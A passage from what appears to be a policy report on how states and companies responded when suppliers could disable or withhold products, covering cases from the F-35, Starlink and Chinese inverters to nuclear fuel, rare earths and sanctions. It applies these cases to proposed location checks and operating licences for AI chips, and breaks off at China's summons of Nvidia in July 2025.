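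Several governments had doubts about the F-35 in 2025. Portugal, which had not ordered any, questioned the "predictability of our allies", according to *NATO countries are having second thoughts about buying America’s F-35* (Ma, 2025). Spain, which had not ordered any either, ruled the jet out that August in favour of a European fighter. The same week, Swiss lawmakers called for their country to cancel its order after President Trump imposed a 39% tariff, according to *America’s F-35 is stealthy in combat but lights up the radar* (Ma, 2025). Switzerland kept the jet but now expects to buy about 30 instead of 36. *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026) attributes the cut to the extra 1.1 billion francs that keeping all 36 would have cost.

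Canada has moved furthest from the F-35. By June 2026 it wanted many Swedish Gripen fighters and far fewer F-35s, according to *Wer bekommt die nächsten elf F-35?* (aero.de, 2026). But Canada was also in a trade dispute with an American president who talked of annexing it. The Gripen would only partly reduce Canada's dependence on the United States, because the jet's engine is American.

Other allies bought more F-35s. By August 2025, Britain had added 12, Belgium 11 and Denmark at least 10 (Fortune, 2025). Denmark finalised an order for 16 even though Trump wanted to take over Greenland, which is Danish territory (Aviation Week, *Denmark Finalizes 2nd F-35 Order Despite Production Fire, Trump Threats*). Germany may order more now that its joint fighter project with France has failed (Sprenger, 2026, *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes*).

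Even Turkey, which the United States expelled from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, came back. It is now giving up those defences, and Trump said on 1 December 2026 that it would get its F-35s (Aviation Week's *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey*). Buyers probably stay with the F-35 largely because no European company sells a stealth fighter.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and on its military version, Starshield. SpaceX has repeatedly used its ability to disable service. In autumn 2022, terminals stopped working as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region. Ukrainian officials later said the troops had entered areas where Starlink had blocked service to keep Russians from using it, according to Fortune (2023). Townley and Powell recount that in 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's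 "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, then said he would never do so.

In February 2026 this power worked in Ukraine's favour when SpaceX disconnected Starlink terminals that Ukraine had not registered, cutting off Russian units that used smuggled ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes panic on Russian military channels. *Russia Scrambles to Restore Connectivity as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield C2* reports that Russia's search for substitutes had "limited results", though its publisher, Ukrinform, is Ukraine's state news agency. The episode is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to disable smuggled AI chips, because a register of lawful users was enough to shut out many unauthorised ones.

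SpaceX also limited how fast a terminal could move while staying connected, to stop Russian forces from guiding drones with Starlink. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield. But on 14 October, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connection above about 160 km/h. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, then rose again. Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications specialist quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), said Ukrainian forces had no warning.

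The speed cap on Starlink disconnected Ukrainian interceptors as they chased Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at about 400 km/h. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a strike commander as saying that "all operations are on hold". The cap was meant to stop unauthorised users, but within months it was restricting Ukraine, the authorised user. Importers could reasonably ask whether a lock meant for smuggled chips might also come to restrict chips bought legally.

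It is still unclear who ordered the cap, so a buyer in Ukraine's position can't easily tell whether to fear the company or the government. Musk first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield. American officials told reporters that the order had come from inside the White House, but Trump denied giving it. When full speeds returned on 24 October, Musk said that SpaceX itself had throttled the service (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*). By 12 November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was telling European leaders about new restrictions (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*).

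Ukraine is trying to keep its current supplier while looking for backups. Its Starshield contract expires in 2027, and in November it was urgently seeking talks on a new one, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Axe (2026), in *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*, points to signs that Ukraine has adopted an Israeli satellite system for long-range strikes. The EU's defence commissioner expects that from 2027 Ukraine will have access to Govsatcom, a European pool of government satellite services (Vivdych, 2026, *EU defense commissioner*). But Govsatcom can't match Starlink, and formal talks that began in March 2026 had produced no breakthrough by late October, according to NV's *EU moves to curb Elon Musk’s Starlink dominance with five-pronged strategy*.

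Ukraine's allies have more time to build alternatives. The EU is building IRIS², a network of 348 communications satellites plus 66 for defence and emergencies. Launches should start in 2029 and services in 2030 (ten Houten, 2026, *Europe builds its own satellite networks to rival Starlink*). The October cap may have raised political support for IRIS², but the project predates it. The European Commission proposed the network nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and signed the implementation agreement two months before the cap.

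Some alternatives to Starlink still depend on US companies. Canada has backed its satellite operator Telesat with a CA$2.3 billion contract for the Lightspeed network (Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*), but Telesat has booked SpaceX rockets to launch the satellites. Four European telecoms companies want to bid together for satellite frequencies, with a key role for AST SpaceMobile. Because AST is based in Texas, the plan would protect them against Musk but not against the US government.

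Hedging may also provoke the supplier's government. Ten Houten reports that the American ambassador to the EU has threatened "devastating" measures if plans to reserve frequencies for European companies harm Starlink.

The cap seems to have made Europeans warier of other American companies. NV reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, has assured its European customers that it won't abruptly cut them off. This supports the critics' claim that suspicion of one product can spread to other suppliers from the same country.

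### Chinese-made buses and solar inverters

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested a new Yutong bus from China and a three-year-old Dutch VDL bus inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside networks, according to its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The Dutch bus accepted software changes only through a physical connection. The Yutong bus had a mobile data link that gave the manufacturer access to its battery and power systems, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus, according to ScandAsia.

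Yutong says remote control is technically impossible. According to the company, updates need the operator's approval and do not affect the vehicle's controls (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). The test showed that Yutong had access, but not that it had ever used that access to stop a bus or planned to.

Ruter kept its Chinese buses. According to Bus-News, they are simple enough for Ruter to disconnect quickly, and it can delay updates when necessary. Ruter also promised stricter security requirements for future purchases. MojaNorwegia reports that the chairman of the Norwegian parliament's transport committee wanted Norway to stop buying Chinese buses altogether, when it already had 1,268 on order.

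Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, had 469 Chinese electric buses in November 2025, 262 of them made by Yutong. After the Norwegian test, it began looking for ways to close the security gap while keeping the buses in service. Its chief operating officer said the problem affected every vehicle with Chinese electronics, whoever made it. Denmark's civil protection agency knew of no case in which anyone had shut down a bus remotely.

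Solar inverters, which convert electricity from solar panels into the form the grid uses, raise the same fear on a larger scale. Most are connected to the internet for maintenance. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere, apparently after a command from China during a dispute over sales rights. Christoph Podewils, who heads a trade group of European solar manufacturers, told DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", which would mean that European buyers can choose only which company holds it.

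On 12 November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to bar Chinese companies from remote access to the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts (LRT, *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access*, 2024). The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size. New plants had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026 (pv magazine, 2024). Lithuanians can still buy and install Chinese inverters, because the law covers only manufacturers' remote access without a third party (pv Europe, *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*).

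The European Commission went further in April 2026 and barred EU-funded projects from using certain Chinese inverters. Some European companies are exploring other suppliers, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). But the curbs apply only to new and unfinished projects, so more than 200 gigawatts of Chinese inverters remain connected to European grids, Reuters reports. European manufacturers had lobbied for restrictions and stand to gain from them, which makes it hard to separate security fears from industrial policy.

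### Chipmaking machines

The product closest to AI chips is the lithography equipment used to make them. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan (South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). Its sources were anonymous, and ASML declined to comment. According to TNW (2024), the sources said ASML might do this through the software updates the machines need during maintenance.

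TSMC has an obvious reason to accept such a switch, since it would make its factories less worth seizing. But TSMC can't buy the machines from anyone else, so it might keep ordering them even if the switch worried it.

### How often suspicion led to replacement

| Response | Buyers | Main other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moved orders away from the supplier | Canada (F-35), EU-funded projects (inverters) | Trade dispute and annexation threats; support for European industry |
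| Kept the product and built or bought an alternative | EU, China and India (GPS), Ukraine and its allies (Starlink) | Industrial and military ambitions |
| Kept the product and limited the connection | Two F-35 partners, Ruter in Norway, Lithuania | Cost of replacing working equipment |
| Ordered fewer because of cost | Switzerland (F-35) | Price above budget |
| Ordered more | Britain, Belgium and Denmark (F-35) | No comparable jet |

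Buyers in this group rarely replaced a foreign supplier completely. Canada and the EU moved only some of their purchases, and both had strong reasons besides fear of a remote shutdown. More often, buyers paid for a second source while they kept using the first. This is slow as well as expensive. Galileo took nearly 18 years from proposal to first service, and IRIS² will take about eight if it keeps to schedule. The group over-represents suspicious buyers, because those who never worried about their connected equipment rarely make the news.

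Proof that a supplier could disable a product did not reliably predict what buyers did. Canada turned away from the F-35 although nobody had proved the rumour that it could be disabled remotely, while Ruter kept its Yutong buses after confirming that Yutong had access to them. Whether buyers could block the connection themselves seems to have mattered more. They can do this with a bus or an inverter, which works without a link to its manufacturer, but a Starlink terminal is useless without Starlink, so Ukraine could only accept the risk or find another network.

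Among the designs proposed for AI chips, location verification would leave an owner in roughly Ruter's position, and an operating licence would leave it in Ukraine's. The owner of a licensed chip couldn't block the supplier's access, as Lithuania did, without stopping the chip. Licences would therefore probably push importers towards other suppliers more than buses and inverters did.

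## How states responded to embargoes and sanctions

Governments were refusing to sell things long before anyone could switch off a product from abroad. These older cut-offs show how much buyers hedge when they mainly fear that suppliers will refuse to sell. A shutdown switch would add to that hedging. The best-known examples are American export rules for satellites, American controls on nuclear fuel, China's restrictions on rare earths, and financial sanctions on Russia.

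### Satellites without American parts

From 1999, a new American law treated commercial satellites and all their parts as weapons, placing them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department enforces. Congress passed the law after two American companies allegedly helped China work out why its rockets were failing.

The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a European company needed Washington's permission to export a satellite containing even one such part, for example to launch it on a Chinese rocket. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that Washington denied fewer than 1% of ITAR licence applications from 2003 to 2006. American companies still reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales over those years, or about 17% of their foreign sales, mainly because licences took so long.

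European companies responded by replacing American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, and European engineers redesigned a star tracker (a sensor that measures which way a satellite is pointing) with French components. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that licence delays had led the company to buy less from the United States. The cost to the buyers is unclear.

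The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–06. Industry leaders and defence officials blamed the export rules. The Space Review reports that Alcatel doubled its market share to over 20% between 1998 and 2004.

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) disputes that explanation. The American share had recovered to 69% by 2013, a year before the rules were loosened. The industry also counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the early fall came from satellites ordered before 1999. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005. Meanwhile, the collapse of the dot-com boom had bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.

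The Air Force's figures support part of this argument. American companies had built most of the large low-orbit constellations of the late 1990s, which inflated their earlier share. Among the big communications satellites in geostationary orbit, the American share of launches fell only from 72% to 62%. Some foreign buyers clearly avoided American parts. In a 2014 Commerce Department survey, 257 American companies said the rules had encouraged this, although these companies wanted looser rules. This hedging probably explains only a small part of the fall in the American share.

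The hedge was also flawed. SpaceNews reports that Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, learned that some of its American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts as ordinary commercial ones since about 2000. At least some of its "ITAR-free" satellites had therefore contained ITAR parts, and by 2013 it had dropped the product line.

The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) warned that when foreign buyers avoid American parts, the US government learns less about the space capabilities their countries are developing. Critics of shutdown powers make the same argument about AI chips. The 2012 warning came from two departments that help run the export controls, although they were asking Congress for permission to relax them. Congress gave permission but kept the ban on sales to China, which had been the main market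 for ITAR-free satellites.

### Nuclear fuel from the United States

Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from under 1% to about 3 or 4%. In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. It required customers to accept controls against the spread of nuclear weapons, much as supporters of compute governance hope to attach conditions to chips.

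In 1973 Washington replaced its flexible contracts with much stricter ones. Customers had to sign eight years before the first delivery and pay for fixed amounts over ten years, whether or not they needed them. The Arab oil embargo then made nuclear power more attractive, and orders soared. By June 1974 existing and requested contracts covered reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but the American plants could supply reactors totaling only about 320,000.

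Washington stopped signing contracts that month because it was short of capacity, not because of a political quarrel. In August it accepted 33 of the 78 pending foreign requests. For the other 45, it offered contracts that depended on regulators approving plutonium as a reactor fuel. It then closed its order book until July 1978, though customers with existing contracts kept their fuel. Politics did affect the exceptions, because Washington signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran during the suspension to honour promises President Nixon had made.

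The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 95-242*) made matters worse. It committed the United States to "act reliably" as a fuel supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies, but it tightened export conditions and required Washington to renegotiate existing agreements. The United States also claimed a right to approve what customers did with spent fuel, so its control continued after delivery.

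Customers hedged by buying from the Soviet Union and building their own plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed a company, Urenco, in 1971. France led a second group, Eurodif, with Spain, Belgium, Italy and Iran. Eurodif planned enough capacity by 1982 to refuel about 100 large reactors a year. In 1974, an American company estimated that a slightly smaller plant using the same technology would cost nearly $3 billion. Eurodif's members had each promised to buy part of its output, and some ended up with more fuel than they needed.

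A letter from the Department of Energy (1979) to the American nuclear regulator gives unusually direct evidence of hedging. West German utilities had cancelled American fuel contracts for two reactors, and the department expected to lose the contracts for two more. The owners of one reactor, Philippsburg-2, had no complaint about the service but feared that the 1978 law would delay export licences. All four reactors still needed fuel, so their owners were switching to a European supplier to avoid a possible delay.

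*Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the United States had contracts for about 71% of other countries' enrichment needs in 1979. The Department of Energy expected this share to fall to 43% by 1990. GAO concluded that relying on enrichment as a lever against proliferation had become "outdated and unrealistic".

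American unreliability was only one reason Europeans built their own enrichment plants. Urenco and Eurodif both predate the 1974 freeze, and in an earlier report GAO found that plans for these plants were one reason Europeans had little interest in American contracts that spring. At the end of May, European countries were expected to request fuel for only seven reactors. A month later they had made 33 requests. They returned to the American supplier partly because the oil crisis had sped up their nuclear programmes and partly because they had begun to doubt that their own plants would be ready on time.

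Technology mattered more later on. Urenco's gas centrifuges needed about 5% as much electricity as the older American process. According to E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry’s US revival*, the United States still led the world in nuclear fuel in 1985, but its only commercial enrichment plant is now Urenco's, in New Mexico.

Whether this defeated the American controls depends on where the buyers went. GAO saw some advantages in European enrichment, because customers with several suppliers had less excuse to build their own plants. International fuel reserves later served the same purpose. Brazil was a more worrying case. American companies lost reactor orders there partly because the United States limited exports of enrichment technology, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*. West Germany won the business in 1975 by agreeing to help Brazil build enrichment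 and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, so the hedge spread the technology that Washington wanted to contain.

### Rare earths from China

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, phones and missiles. In September 2010, during a dispute over the Senkaku islands, China informally held back shipments to Japan, which bought 85 to 90% of its rare earths from China.

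Japan tried almost every hedge available. The government stockpiled metals and set aside 100 billion yen (about $1.2 billion at the time) to secure supplies. Manufacturers found ways to use less, such as putting dysprosium, one of the scarcer metals, only near the surface of a magnet. In 2011 a state-backed Japanese venture agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Lynas is now the largest producer outside China and has reserved 75% of its heavy rare earth output for Japan, according to Caixin Global's *After China curbs, Japan secures 75% of Lynas heavy rare earths* (2026). A deal to develop mines in Vietnam was much less successful, and Vietnamese production was still limited more than a decade later (Argus Media, 2022).

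*What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy* (Solís and Tagami, 2026) puts China's share of Japan's rare earth imports at 85% in 2009 and 58% in 2020. *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (World Economic Forum, 2023) gives a similar fall, from 90% to 60%, and adds that Japan's consumption had halved. If imports fell as much as consumption, Japan's purchases from China dropped by about two-thirds, and using less contributed more to that drop than finding new suppliers did. High prices in 2011 would have encouraged some of the reduction in use even without fear of another cut-off.

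Japan may since have lost some of this progress. China supplied about 76% of its rare earth imports in January 2026, according to *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* (Maekawa and Inajima, 2026). One month is weak evidence because shipments vary, but the share was almost as high a year earlier. TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use* cites figures showing that China's share of Japan's rare earth metal imports, excluding compounds, rose from about 50% in 2018 to 63% in 2024. Japan never found enough supply outside China for several of the heavier rare earths.

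Tagami explains that substitution is difficult because refining rare earths cleanly is expensive and the market is small, so Chinese producers can raise output and push prices below what a new refinery needs to survive. Private companies may then refuse to invest unless governments promise to buy everything they produce. An established supplier can therefore discourage hedging by cutting its prices, without making threats.

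China could still cut off rare earth supplies after fifteen years of Japanese hedging. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It extended the controls that October, then suspended the extension. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo regards China's controls as retaliation for American limits on chips. He expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to replace part of the supply. Triolo is a consultant who has long criticised the American chip controls, but the United States did start looking for other sources of rare earths.

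On 6 January 2026 China tightened export controls on Japan again, this time on goods with possible military uses, including seven rare earths. The World Economic Forum had suggested in 2023 that diversification had protected Japan from a second embargo. Diversification may have reduced the harm from the new controls, but it did not deter China from imposing them.

### Payments and reserves

Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power over other countries rests mainly on financial services, while China's rests on manufacturing. Russia has done more than any other large economy to escape American financial power. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians discussed cutting its banks off from the SWIFT messaging network, and Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several of them. Russia then built its own messaging network, SPFS, and a national card system called Mir.

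Both systems proved useful in 2022, when the EU had several large Russian banks removed from SWIFT and the American card companies left Russia. Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia kept working in Russian shops because a state-owned company was already processing domestic payments. The new systems helped much less abroad. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir that autumn after the US Treasury warned that they might face sanctions.

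China launched its own payment system, CIPS, in 2015. It is only a partial alternative to SWIFT, because it settles payments in China's currency, while SWIFT carries messages about payments in any currency. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions through SWIFT. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024. Fear of sanctions is only one reason for its growth, because China would want its currency to be used more widely anyway.

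Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. *Seizing central bank assets* (Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues, 2025) lists such freezes since 1914, few of them on that scale. A freeze is closer to remote disablement than to refusal of supply. Russia had prepared for it by selling most of its dollar assets and buying nearly 2,000 tonnes of gold. But it had also moved much of the money into euros, and European governments joined the freeze. A second supplier is therefore a poor hedge if its government is likely to side with the first supplier's government.

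Foreign governments can't freeze or seize gold that a central bank keeps at home, so gold holdings are a good measure of how much central banks fear sanctions. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, found that central banks in emerging markets hold a larger share of their reserves in gold when they risk sanctions. Many of the largest yearly increases came when a central bank was under sanctions or had reason to expect them. McDowell (2023), in *The Anti-Dollar Gold Rush*, also found that gold reserves grew faster in countries under sanctions or at higher risk of them.

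This is the best statistical evidence of hedging in any of the four cases, because it compares many countries, including some with little to fear. It still needs careful interpretation, since a central bank with 10% of its reserves in gold would have 18% after the gold price doubled, even if it bought none. Gold also earns no interest, and its price can drop sharply, as it did in the first half of 2026 after a record high the previous autumn.

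The dollar's share of the world's foreign-currency reserves has fallen slowly, from about 71% in 1999 to 58% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund. Most of that fall came before the 2014 sanctions on Russia, and the share barely moved in the two years after the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves. Rich countries with little reason to fear American sanctions have also diversified their reserves. The states most at risk have therefore gained some protection, but too few others have followed them to weaken the dollar much.

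### States that complied instead of hedging

A state that depends heavily on a supplier may respond to a threat by doing what the supplier wants. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied why countries did or did not try to build nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000. American sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already under way. But from the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, states that relied on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start one. After that, only fairly isolated governments went ahead, and they were the least likely to give in to sanctions. Sanctions therefore seem to have hardly ever worked if one counts only the cases where they were imposed.

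Miller's finding is the strongest evidence against the view that a supplier's power mainly drives customers away, but it applies only partly to AI chips. South Korea and Taiwan, two countries Miller examined closely, relied on American military protection as well as American trade, so they risked far more than the loss of one product. A state can also comply and hedge at the same time. West Germany built no nuclear weapons, but its utilities still moved their fuel contracts to a European supplier.

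The threat also has to come with a believable promise not to punish states that comply. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that a government has no reason to hold back if it expects to be punished anyway. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its leader. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 although Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. An importer that accepts location checks on its chips and is then refused more chips would similarly learn that compliance does not guarantee supply.

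### When substitutes lasted

| Case | Main cut-off or threat | Main hedges | Change in dependence | What happened to the supplier's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Slow licences and control of re-exports | European parts | US market share fell from 63% to 42%, then rose to 69% by 2013 | The ban on sales to China stayed in place |
| Nuclear fuel | No new contracts for four years, then stricter conditions | Urenco, Eurodif and Soviet supply | US share of foreign needs was 71% in 1979, with 43% forecast for 1990 | It weakened greatly |
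| Rare earths | Informal halt to shipments | Lower use, stockpiles and Australian supply | China's share fell from 85–90% to about 60%, and may have risen since | China used it again in 2025 and 2026 |
| Payments and reserves | Exclusion from networks and frozen assets | National payment systems and gold | Russia's domestic payments became independent, while the dollar's share of reserves fell slowly | It remained strong outside Russia |

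Nuclear fuel was the only case in which customers built a lasting replacement that greatly reduced the supplier's power. They had started before the freeze, so it sent business to existing projects. Several rich governments shared the cost, and Eurodif's members promised to buy its output. Urenco's centrifuges were also cheaper to run, which gave customers a reason to stay after fears about supply had faded. Japan also had the money and motive to replace Chinese rare earths, but Chinese refiners remained cheaper.

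How severe a cut-off was seems to have mattered less than how good the alternatives were. The United States lost much of the uranium enrichment market because of a capacity shortage followed by slow licensing. Freezing $300 billion of a central bank's money hardly affected the dollar's share of reserves, partly because the main alternatives were the currencies of governments that had joined the freeze. If AI chips follow the same pattern, a shutdown switch would hurt American sales most once another supplier had a chip that buyers would want even without the threat of a shutdown.

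Building alternatives also took a long time. Urenco, founded in 1971, still had only a small share of the market in 1980, and Japan needed about a decade to bring China's share below 60%. A supplier could therefore use its power for years before its sales suffered much, and by then the buyers' new factories might be too far along to stop.

Like the examples of buses and fighter jets, these cases probably make hedging look more common than it is. When a buyer is refused a licence, waits six months and applies again, the episode leaves almost no record. Miller's work points to another gap, since a threat that succeeds may never lead to a sanction that can be counted. But some successful hedges are hidden too, because a supplier may never try to cut off a well-protected buyer. A fairer test would start with every licence a government refused over several years and track what each buyer did next,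 including those that did nothing.

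## China's response to American chip controls

China has faced American chip controls for longer than any other large buyer of AI chips, so the order of events there helps separate fear of remote disablement from other motives. American researchers proposed operating licences for AI chips in January 2024. The Chip Security Act, which calls for a study of ways to modify a chip's functionality, reached Congress in May 2025. China had other reasons for anything it did before those dates.

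| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | None directly related | First national chip fund, 139 billion yuan |
| 2015 | Refusal of Intel processors for the Tianhe-2 supercomputer | Replacement with Chinese accelerators by 2018 |
| May 2019 to September 2020 | Restrictions on Huawei | Huawei's stockpile, and a second fund of 204 billion yuan |
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips, chipmaking tools and servicing | Heavy buying of tools, and a third fund of 344 billion yuan in May 2024 |
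| May 2025 | Chip Security Act introduced | None announced |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell H20 chips again | Summons of Nvidia on 31 July, then pressure not to buy |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 chips | Limits on imports, with first deliveries reported in August |

### Chip funding and supercomputers before 2019

China's government had named lithography a strategic technology in an early national science plan, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. In September 2014 the government set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion at the time). China could still buy nearly any commercial chip it wanted, but it was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the scale of American surveillance had also given Chinese officials reason to distrust American technology, though for fear of spying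 rather than of a shutdown.

In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply newer processors for Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that was then the world's fastest. It said that Chinese supercomputers were being used for nuclear weapons research. Tianhe-2's engineers had planned to roughly double its peak speed with the new processors. The machine kept running on the ones it already had.

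In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place at 93 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), against 34 for Tianhe-2. It used only Chinese processors. The refusal can't have started the project, though people often cite TaihuLight as proof that the refusal backfired. A processor takes years to design, and the same family of Chinese chips had already powered a supercomputer in 2011. The refusal may have brought the project more money or attention.

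Tianhe-2's upgrade is better evidence of a response. Its engineers replaced Intel's accelerator chips with a Chinese design but kept Intel's main processors, and the machine reached 61 petaflops by 2018. The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade by about three years and led to a partial substitute.

### Huawei's stockpile

In May 2019 the United States began to require licences for sales of American technology to Huawei. A year later it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and gave the factories until mid-September 2020 to finish existing orders. Huawei used the time to stockpile as many chips as it could. Its inventories had already grown by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion), although that figure includes finished products and ordinary materials. The stockpile delayed the damage but did not prevent it. Huawei's revenue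 fell by almost 29% in 2021, though partly because it had sold one of its phone businesses.

President Xi Jinping visited the starting point of the Communist army's Long March in the same month that Washington restricted Huawei, and declared that a new Long March had begun (박, 2026, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*). In October 2019 China set up a second national chip fund, about 47% larger than the first. Officials had started planning the fund in 2018, before Washington restricted Huawei, when an American supply ban briefly brought the telecoms company ZTE close to collapse.

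The United States also persuaded the Netherlands in 2019 to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. CNAS (2025) credits this with forcing China into years of expensive reverse engineering. But Chinese chipmakers could still buy the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and learned to make much better chips with them than the US government had expected.

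### Chipmaking machines bought ahead of controls

The American controls of October 2022 blocked sales to China of advanced AI chips and some chipmaking tools. They also barred American engineers from servicing certain machines there, and American toolmakers began to pull out their staff, according to Fortune (2024). Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines, but Chinese chipmakers had learned that equipment they had already bought could suddenly lose support. This happened more than a year before anyone proposed operating licences for AI chips.

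China responded to the controls by buying more foreign chipmaking equipment. Its spending on chipmaking tools rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI. In late 2023, the economist Sander Tordoir said Beijing was on a "buying spree" before Dutch controls took effect, as quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the share of each big toolmaker's worldwide revenue coming from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. This suggests some central direction, but the committee wants tighter controls, and a country building many chip factories would need a lot of tools anyway.

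China's annual share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to a peak of 41% in 2024, then fell to 33% in 2025. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reports a share of 42% in the quarter of the Nvidia summons, which is about the 2024 average, and customers must order such machines months ahead. The share was back to 14% by the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Chinese customers bought the machines because they expected to be refused them later, and these purchases were already declining when Chinese officials were warning about remote shutdown.

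In September 2026 several outlets reported that Chinese companies had bought equipment up to three years ahead. The claim comes from the Financial Times, so these reports are a single piece of evidence. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 credits the Financial Times in *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). TNW repeats the figure in *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, but notes that it has not verified the Financial Times's reporting on Chinese lithography.

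The claim also covers only two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which bought enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of planned expansion. It does not cover AI chips or spare parts for machines already in use. Lithography machines stay useful for much longer than AI chips, so stockpiling them is a good hedge against a refusal of supply. But they need regular servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict, and extra machines offer little protection against that.

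China's internet companies stockpiled AI chips in much the same way. In 2023, four of them reportedly ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips that American rules still allowed. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese customers reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Washington blocked that April. In both cases, fear of losing access increased American sales while they were still legal.

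The Chinese government set up a third chip fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). CSIS says the fund gives priority to chipmaking equipment because of the tighter American controls. Reuters had reported the plan for the fund in September 2023, before American researchers proposed operating licences in January 2024.

### The summons of 31 July 2025

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall within American export limits. The American government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, but said in mid-July that it would allow sales again. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that let their makers control devices remotely, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. Two days later the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. On 31 July China's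 internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia.

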